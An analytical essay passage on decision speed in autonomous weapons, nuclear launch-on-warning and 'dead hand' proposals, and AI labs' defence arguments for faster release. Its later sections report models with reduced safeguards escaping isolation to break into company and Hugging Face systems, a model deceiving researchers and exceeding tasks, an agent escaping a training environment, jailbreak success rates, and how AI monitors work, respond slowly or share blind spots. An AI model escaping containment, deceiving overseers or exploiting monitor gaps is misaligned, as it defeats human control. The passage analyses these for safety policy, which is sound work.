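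Their account fits Epic Fury well, where the software produced targets faster than people can be shown to have judged them. It fits a Phalanx less well, because a ship's officers can judge in advance that anything flying at them at 900 metres a second is almost certainly a weapon. Judging in advance is much harder on a battlefield with civilians, where the right choice depends on details that nobody can list beforehand. A contributor to a *Policy Roundtable* on AI and international security makes the related point that decisions outside a laboratory require abstract conclusions under uncertainty.

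Commanders are right that a slower force may lose when the task is narrow, the target is plainly hostile and seconds count. They have given much less evidence that speed matters in choosing targets for a campaign, where a correct decision after an hour will often do as much good as one after a minute, and a wrong decision may bring another country into the war.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

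The Pentagon is now reorganising its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that will speed up the adoption of drones and robots throughout the American forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a target of beginning operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January and seek the necessary legislation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

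The stated reasons for the command are mostly about adaptability and cost, although its name and timetable suggest a race. Hegseth said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system that can adapt, and he wants engineers and soldiers to improve drones together. The memo gives the mission as building large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. The command could serve that purpose even if an officer approved every shot, and many "unmanned" weapons are controlled remotely by a pilot with a screen and a joystick.

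Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and he spoke of achieving military dominance for decades. This is evidence of competition, but it would support the race claim if the Pentagon were also removing human approval because a rival had done so, or cutting tests to keep up. The command's plans show neither. The White House's pressure for speed elsewhere comes closer. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves less time for evaluation. They add that the requirement may defeat its own purpose, because soldiers will learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and will work around it.

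## Nuclear forces: whether faster response makes states safer

A warship may have only half a minute's warning of an anti-ship missile. A nuclear missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Others would need much of that time to establish what was happening and then to carry out the president's order, which would leave him less time to decide what to do. Two American specialists have therefore proposed that software should be able to order a nuclear response by itself.

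### Where the thirty minutes go

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of how the United States would respond to a Russian attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent much of his career studying accidental nuclear war.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | American satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
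| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Staff alert the president and call his advisers |
| 9 to 10 | A senior commander briefs him on the threat and his options |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while ground radars begin to detect the missiles |
| 17 to 22 | Officers verify his identity and send the order, and crews unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos |
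| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this timetable the president has seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes. In Blair's timetable, ten minutes pass before the president begins to deliberate and five more between his decision and the first launch, so he would have no time to decide.

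Software could speed up some of these steps. If it let the commander finish briefing the president at minute two, the president would gain eight minutes. But ground radars would still not detect the missiles until they came within range at about minute ten, so the president would have evidence from only one kind of sensor during the extra time.

### Launch on warning

The deadline exists because about 400 American missiles stand in fixed silos whose locations Russia knows. Launch on warning means firing such missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. A president may lose the missiles by waiting, but cannot recall them after launch. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, argues that this pressure to use the missiles or lose them may predispose a president to launch.

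Supporters value the option to launch on warning mainly as a deterrent, because an enemy gains little by attacking silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that the argument dates back to the Cold War. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, thought the option would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". A directive under President Reagan said that the United States should not rely on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain whether it would.

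In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, noticed that the problem of empty silos also applied to the American response, because the missiles would strike Soviet silos that had already fired. Launching would not save the people whom the incoming warheads were about to kill. It could limit the damage only by destroying weapons that the Soviets had held back. Odom also thought the warning systems were not good enough to justify a launch. He advised the government to drop the option, but the government kept it.

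### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are reducing the few minutes the president has to decide how to respond to an attack. They point to cruise missiles that are hard to detect and to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. They quote an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They suggest an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch.

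Lowther and McGiffin (2024) describe the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Each new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and remind the president of his earlier choice. In automatic mode, which he could switch on during a crisis, the software would itself match the attack to one of his chosen responses and authorise the launch. Several different algorithms would have to agree on what the data meant, and if they disagreed, a person would step in. The president would tell the adversary that the system was on, to discourage an attack.

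Their best argument is that the president would make the choice in peacetime, with days to question advisers, and might well choose more wisely than he would in seven minutes. Presidents don't take part in regular nuclear exercises, so a real alarm would be their first practice. But manual mode would provide the same benefit. Automatic mode also lets the software decide that an attack is real. That would conflict with the American commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which a US diplomat restated in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

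The new weapons are also a weaker reason for haste than they seem. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up before it glides to its target, is slower over long distances than an ordinary ballistic missile. Leaders would have more warning, although they might not know where the vehicle would land. Stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines are a real danger, but Blair expects sensors to miss them for their entire flight, and software cannot speed up the response to an attack that nobody has detected. A state defends against such a surprise by being able to respond afterwards.

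### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union reportedly had a dead hand of its own, called Perimeter. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give this account of how it worked:

1. Leaders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
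3. If they detected one, the system checked for communications with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

In the interviews, some former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated or built a dead hand but never put it into service, while others said that Perimeter was active. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 article doesn't mention the officers and describes a system that treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign of attack and then launches. Their 2019 article cites Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it.

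If Horowitz and colleagues are right, Perimeter's main purpose was to let Soviet leaders wait before launching. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. This would explain why they kept it secret, which would have made no sense if it was meant to frighten an enemy. Lowther and McGiffin say that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose, but their automatic mode would respond to incoming missiles. Perimeter would retaliate only after nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake for something else. It is therefore a precedent for automatic retaliation after an attack, but a poor one for automatic launch on warning.

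### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported five incoming American missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

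An automatic system that relied on those satellites would have treated the false alarm as a real attack. Supporters of a dead hand can reply that the United States checks its satellites against radars, and that no sensible president would choose an automatic response to only five missiles. Petrov later said a real attack would have involved many more. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so the incident doesn't prove that one man prevented a war.

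An American false alarm four years earlier involved a much larger apparent attack. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles approaching North America. Officers directly checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. A rule against responding automatically to small attacks would not have helped, because the simulated attack was massive. Requiring several algorithms to agree would not have helped either if they had all read the simulated data. Software could have made the same check as the officers, but only if its designers had foreseen that test data might enter the live system.

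When attacks are very rare, even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a system gives one false alarm every ten years and that a surprise attack happens once in a thousand years. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in one tense week is 1 percent, and the system is no more prone to error than usual, about five in six alarms that week would be real. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be on only at such times, which strengthens their case. But the one alarm in six that is false could start a nuclear war. The share of false alarms could be higher still if, as O'Brien expects, an adversary feeds false data to American sensors before a conflict and attacks the sensors once it begins.

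Waiting is the most reliable way to check a warning of a missile attack. After ten minutes, radar data can contradict the satellite data, and after half an hour it is clear whether any warheads have exploded.

### Forces that can wait

Whether a leader can safely wait depends on what would survive the attack. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived.

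Submarines are a less extravagant solution, because an enemy cannot find them to target them. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a web page archived in 2017, notes that most deployed American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea and concludes that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch from land. In Blair's timetable, the submarines begin to fire several minutes after the first Russian warheads have exploded, so even the current fast procedure relies partly on forces that can survive an attack. Bombers also give a president more time, because they can take off when a warning arrives and turn back if it proves false.

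A submarine cannot retaliate on orders if nobody is left to give them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) regard an attack on national leaders as the most worrying threat to decision time. The United States already has aircraft that can transmit launch orders if the main command centres are destroyed. O'Brien suggests adding mobile command posts and refuelling the president's plane in mid-air so that it can stay up for longer. He also mentions letters of last resort, in which British prime ministers tell submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Perimeter, the letters allow retaliation after the leaders are dead, but a captain can take hours to establish what has happened.

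Lowther and McGiffin accept that a force able to absorb a first strike could deter an attack. They object that building one would require a radical change to a modernisation programme already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, because they would want missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos. They also fear that a first strike would kill the president and leave the remaining forces hard to command. Those two risks are reasons to protect command posts and communications, but a dead hand would also depend on communications.

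Chambers and colleagues agree that forces that can survive an attack make a launch decision less urgent, but they recommend keeping the option of a prompt launch. A president might want to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons before the enemy could use them, and a rival who knew that the United States could not respond quickly might take more risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics reply that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Neither argument requires software to give the order. Someone can want a prompt option as a deterrent and still want a person to decide whether to use it.

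### How autonomy changes the time available

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that feel least secure about their nuclear forces to take the greatest risks with automation. They also describe how autonomy might leave leaders less time to decide, even if no computer controlled a nuclear weapon.

If a country's army is losing to faster autonomous forces in fighting where decisions set the pace, its leaders may fear that within hours they will no longer be able to command their nuclear missiles. They might put the missiles on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or strike first. Each step would give the other side new reason for the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. An accident could have the same effect. An autonomous weapon might classify a command post as part of the conventional army and destroy it, although the post also controlled nuclear forces. The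 victim could take this for the start of a nuclear attack.

Autonomy could also give leaders more time. Software that sorts satellite images and intercepted signals might show that a rival was not preparing an attack, and more robust communications would make it safer to wait for orders. If crews needed two minutes instead of five to carry out a launch order, the president could take three more minutes to decide. But a procedure with fewer steps gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a rival who sees only that the missiles can now launch sooner may feel less safe.

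Better data processing does not guarantee better warning. In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to judge whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' suspicions, and the program's results then strengthened those suspicions. Modern AI would have a related problem, because nobody has data on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It could detect unusual behaviour by a rival, but that might also mean the rival feared an attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should show what they have measured. Petrov's satellites had detected flashes, and a screen that displayed "flash" would have left the interpretation to him.

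### If AI could find the submarines

The case for waiting weakens if an enemy can find and destroy the hidden forces. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also cite a 2025 reply by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

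Generous and colleagues are less confident. They list new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that large numbers of AI agents could work on cheaply, because proposed solutions are easy to check. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, but this gave them little comfort because a government that made one would keep it secret.

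Horowitz and colleagues explain that an attacker who has found a submarine must still identify it, track it and bring a weapon within range to destroy it, and must do the same to every other submarine at nearly the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and poor communications. AI has improved greatly since 2019, so doubts about its ability to process the data may be out of date, but the limits on range, power and communication are physical and will probably change more slowly.

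Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines. If the chances are independent, he has only a 35 percent chance of destroying them all, and a single survivor could carry about 20 missiles. Even with a 99 percent chance for each submarine, he would miss at least one about a tenth of the time. But the chances might not be independent, because a new detection method that worked on one submarine might work on the whole fleet. The fleet's owner could then suddenly lose its sense of security.

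Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. The danger may be greatest for countries with smaller or more exposed forces. Horowitz and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. If American AI appeared able to track China's mobile launchers, China might decide to launch on warning, and a Chinese false alarm could then kill Americans. China could also respond with decoys or more launchers, which would reduce its need to decide quickly.

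A government with all its missiles in known silos has to decide within half an hour of an attack warning whether to use them. A government with the same sensors and enemy can wait until it knows whether an attack has happened if it has enough missiles safely at sea and a reliable way to command them. How quickly a government must decide therefore depends partly on how it builds its forces. But submarines take many years to build, and a government that feels exposed now may be tempted to install faster software instead.

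## AI developers: defence as a reason to build and release faster

AI developers, like the governments that buy fast systems from them, give defence as a reason to hurry. The developers and their supporters make three separate arguments.

The head-start argument is that defenders need the strongest models before attackers have them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Anthropic made a similar case in April 2026, warning that the strongest models' abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

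The frontier argument is that a careful developer has to keep up with the strongest competitors to influence safety. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building it.

The monitoring argument is that only AI can watch large numbers of AI agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models".

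These arguments support different actions. Giving defenders a head start justifies releasing a model to them before the public, but it justifies building the model sooner only if attackers would otherwise get a similar one first. The frontier argument supports matching rivals' pace, whoever uses the models. The monitoring argument supports building monitors, which need not be the newest models or be for sale.

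### Early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies whose software many others rely on. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations received access.

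A partner has the model search its own code for flaws. Someone then checks each suspected flaw, the owner writes a patch, and customers install it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms checked some of the suspected flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the position on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch:

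| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Still rated high or critical after the check | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to see before they were checked. Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since developers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

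At least some of the partners did better. The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He was right about patches for open-source software, but Firefox is an exception. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, and Anthropic had already decided to let partners publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing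 partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Schneier and Anthropic may partly be talking about different skills when they compare models. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find, and most of the outside tests it cites measure attacks.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits more people and varies what the model will do for each. Neowin reported that the company opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers in April. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. An ordinary user who asks for a working attack on a published flaw gets a refusal or a harmless substitute, such as a program that checks for the flaw. A vetted defender gets the attack code to test whether a patch works. Users of GPT-5.5-Cyber go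 through stronger checks and can also have the model run the attack against a live system they have permission to test.

In June OpenAI began letting security vendors use the vetted-defender level in their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small firm could therefore benefit without applying for access itself. OpenAI's May announcement quotes companies that praise the models but gives no count of flaws fixed, so the programme's results are hard to compare with Glasswing's.

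In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI had presented its approach as an alternative to restricting such models to "a very small group of approved partners". It later became more restrictive itself. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, OpenAI judged that its new model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It would at first give these abilities only to a small group of testers.

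### Whether defenders used the head start

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls it OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but the speed of the release doesn't show that it matched Mythos. ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, provides better evidence. Mythos performed best in May, and by September OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a newer version of the test, on which Astra still did much better than its predecessor. OpenAI had therefore probably caught up with Anthropic on this skill within five months. Open models are further behind, though the NCSC expects that during 2027 they will match the strongest models of December 2026.

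Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public in June. Suppose it takes two weeks to check and report a flaw, two more to patch it and a month for users to install the patch. Defenders would then need about two months to close a flaw found on the first day of the restriction, roughly as long as Mythos stayed restricted. A flaw that nobody checked until the end of May would still be open when the public version came out.

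Defenders had bigger problems than lack of access to the strongest model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or less dangerous, but the customers were also repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic blames the delays in open-source patching on a shortage of people to check, report and fix flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. That should help organisations that can repair their own software, but an overworked volunteer would gain more from another two months before attackers had similar models than from a stronger model to find more flaws. Glasswing therefore supports the case for a slow general release more than the case for faster development.

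### The risks of a model built for defence

A model that can find a software flaw for the owner can also find it for an attacker. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested its models against attempts to trick them into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, though other filters and account checks might stop them.

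Keeping a model away from the public does not remove the danger. During OpenAI's cyber tests in July, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and the next failure may be different.

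Supporters can reply that skill at attacking comes with skill at programming, so anyone who builds a better general model will also make it better at attacking. The developer Simon Willison similarly describes Mythos as a general-purpose model rather than a special hacking tool, though he still thought Anthropic was right to restrict it (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). But if developers would build these models anyway to sell to programmers and offices, defence explains how they release them more than why they build them.

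Another objection is that one company's release leaves its rivals less time to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. Since April 2025 it has included a clause, quoted by AiNews, saying that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed before making any adjustment. Also in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days under competitive pressure. The company said that it had made its testing more efficient.

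Anthropic's release of Mythos is harder to interpret. On 22 May the company wrote that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. Less than six weeks later it released the safer version, which one of its managers called "deliberately more conservative". Its engineers may have solved the problem in that time, or the company may have become more willing to accept the remaining risk, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

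### AI that watches AI

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and each human reviewer can judge one action a minute for eight hours a day. The company would need about 2,100 reviewers, and they might still miss many dangerous actions, since the testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. Some automated monitoring is therefore hard to avoid.

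The system that OpenAI described in August works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word.
2. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning.
3. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes.
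4. If staff cannot rule out a real breach within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

A dangerous agent could thus keep running for an hour, while criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they break into. OpenAI has since automated more of the response. Monitors on the released version of Astra stop suspicious activity automatically, although the company warns that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from November, OpenAI now trains models offline, halts the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice the problem and give the order.

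AI monitors may also share the faults of the models they watch. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent will get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10 percent will still get past both. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The models were answering exam-style questions, not trying to deceive a monitor, but the results give little reason to assume that a second model will catch what the first one misses.

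One remedy is an AI monitor that tries to understand the world but has no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to collude with an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's models, proposed this in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). A rule set in advance, such as one that disconnects any training run that reaches the internet, would also avoid the problem.

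The monitoring argument is a stronger reason to build more capable models if a monitor has to be as capable as the agent it watches. It may not have to be, because it can read the agent's reasoning and the developer can give it more computing time. An older, better-understood model might then be good enough. If the monitor does have to be as capable, every new model needs an equally new monitor, and the developer has to trust two untested systems instead of one.

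OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and the company will not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run more agents on the same chips.

### Bengio's appeal to safety staff

Many people who work on safety at the leading companies accept some version of the frontier argument. On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked them to reconsider in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work (Bengio 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*).

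He concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that a responsible company or country must build such AI first, since in his view none is prepared to build it safely. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He invites staff to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

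Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and left the industry in September. Coxon accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He also described former colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

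The most common reply to Bengio reflects the same attitude. It holds that if a careful researcher resigns and a less careful one replaces her, the company will release the model on the same day with weaker testing. Critics of Bengio's own research add that the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that his alternative may arrive too late to matter.

The argument that departing researchers would be replaced applies better to one researcher than to several hundred. Companies could not easily replace that many specialists, and might have to delay a model because nobody was left to test it. But each researcher would have to believe that the others would leave too, like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. And if most of them left the more careful companies, those companies would slow down first and their less careful rivals would gain ground. In most versions of the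 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, an extra competitor adds to the danger, so a careful company that joins the race has to make the others safer just to offset the danger it adds.

Safety staff can point to at least one occasion when tests inside a company stopped a release.

### GPT-6.1 and the room to wait

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People had expected it to be much better at working without human help,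 so OpenAI gave up a valuable improvement.

OpenAI had slowed down before, pausing part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and holding back its largest training run until 28 August. Anthropic did not join the pause, saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

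A leading developer can therefore wait some weeks even when a close rival does not, which contradicts the strongest form of the race claim, that competition leaves no room for restraint. But OpenAI's wait was short. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, perhaps a month after customers would have had GPT-6.1. It was also well placed to wait, because it had launched three other GPT-6 models in the month it cancelled GPT-6.1. A company with nothing new to sell and a rival six months ahead would find the same decision much harder.

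How much the delay improved safety depends on whether GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, and outsiders would need both models' results to know. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer, which also published Bengio's letter, that scrapping GPT-6.1 looked right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published later, on 16 November, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

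On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They had a reason to emphasise this, because they were arguing for limits that would also bind their rivals. In the same post, *People must remain in control of the future*, they credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they want to limit competition without ending it. They did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, and without such checks a company that waits has to trust its rivals to hold back too.

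## Ways to slow events and limit fast systems

Altman and Brockman want limits that bind OpenAI's rivals too, but a company or an army can also limit its own fast systems without anyone else's agreement. How well a limit works depends on which part of the event it acts on, who can trigger it and how an opponent might get round it. It also matters how much the limit disadvantages a side whose rivals don't adopt it.

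### Limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack

Suppose a navy's armed drone boats guard a strait that 500 merchant ships cross each day, and the boats' software mistakes one harmless ship in 10,000 for an enemy. If the boats may fire on their own anywhere and at any hour, they have about a 5 percent chance of attacking a merchant ship each day. If the navy allows automatic fire for only two hours a day in a fifth of the strait, the same software classifies one-sixtieth as many ships, and the chance falls to about 0.08 percent.

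The navy can also limit the targets, for example by letting the boats fire at missiles but not at ships. Or it can let the boats take only reversible actions by themselves, so that they may jam a suspicious vessel's radio but need an officer's approval to sink it. A commander sets all these limits while planning the patrol, when she has time to think.

An enemy who learns the limits can wait outside the area, or until the two hours are over, and the crew then has to respond at human speed. This matters little if the navy needs automatic fire only while its ships pass a hostile coast, but much more if the enemy can attack anywhere at any time.

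### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders put such limits into a signed document called an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have written advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would write hers for times when events move too fast for her or she is out of contact.

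She would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. A cyber defence that acts in milliseconds would run in slow motion, so that she could examine each decision. An undersea vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean would run at high speed, so that she didn't lose interest. The directive would then set out:

- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather it can work in
- the missions it may carry out
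- the commander's goals and how much risk she accepts
- who is responsible for which functions
- the records it must keep for a later review

The commander who prepared the directive would sign it. Devitt suggests that the commander's superior should understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. Aegis warships' packages of automated behaviour already work similarly, but the directive would also show afterwards who had authorised what. The signature means little if the commander received only part of the relevant information or if signing has become a formality.

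Directives are weakest in cases that nobody foresaw, which is where judgement matters most. Devitt reports extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations seldom covered what happened. Directives are likely to work less well in war, because the enemy is trying to create a situation that the plan doesn't cover. In one of her examples, an uncrewed vessel comes across a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard, and helping might reveal the vessel's position. If the directive doesn't mention rescue, the vessel will presumably not stop to help.

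She replies that machines, unlike patients, won't change their minds and can be limited to tasks simple enough to plan for. That is a good answer for a robot searching a collapsed mine. A directive could also tell a system to stop and ask for instructions in any case the directive didn't cover. The uncrewed vessel could do this if it had a radio link, but a ship with a missile five seconds away could not, because holding fire while it waited would also be a decision.

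The system must also recognise which case it is in. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs made to fool it. An enemy could use such decoys to make the system act wrongly even if the directive has no gaps.

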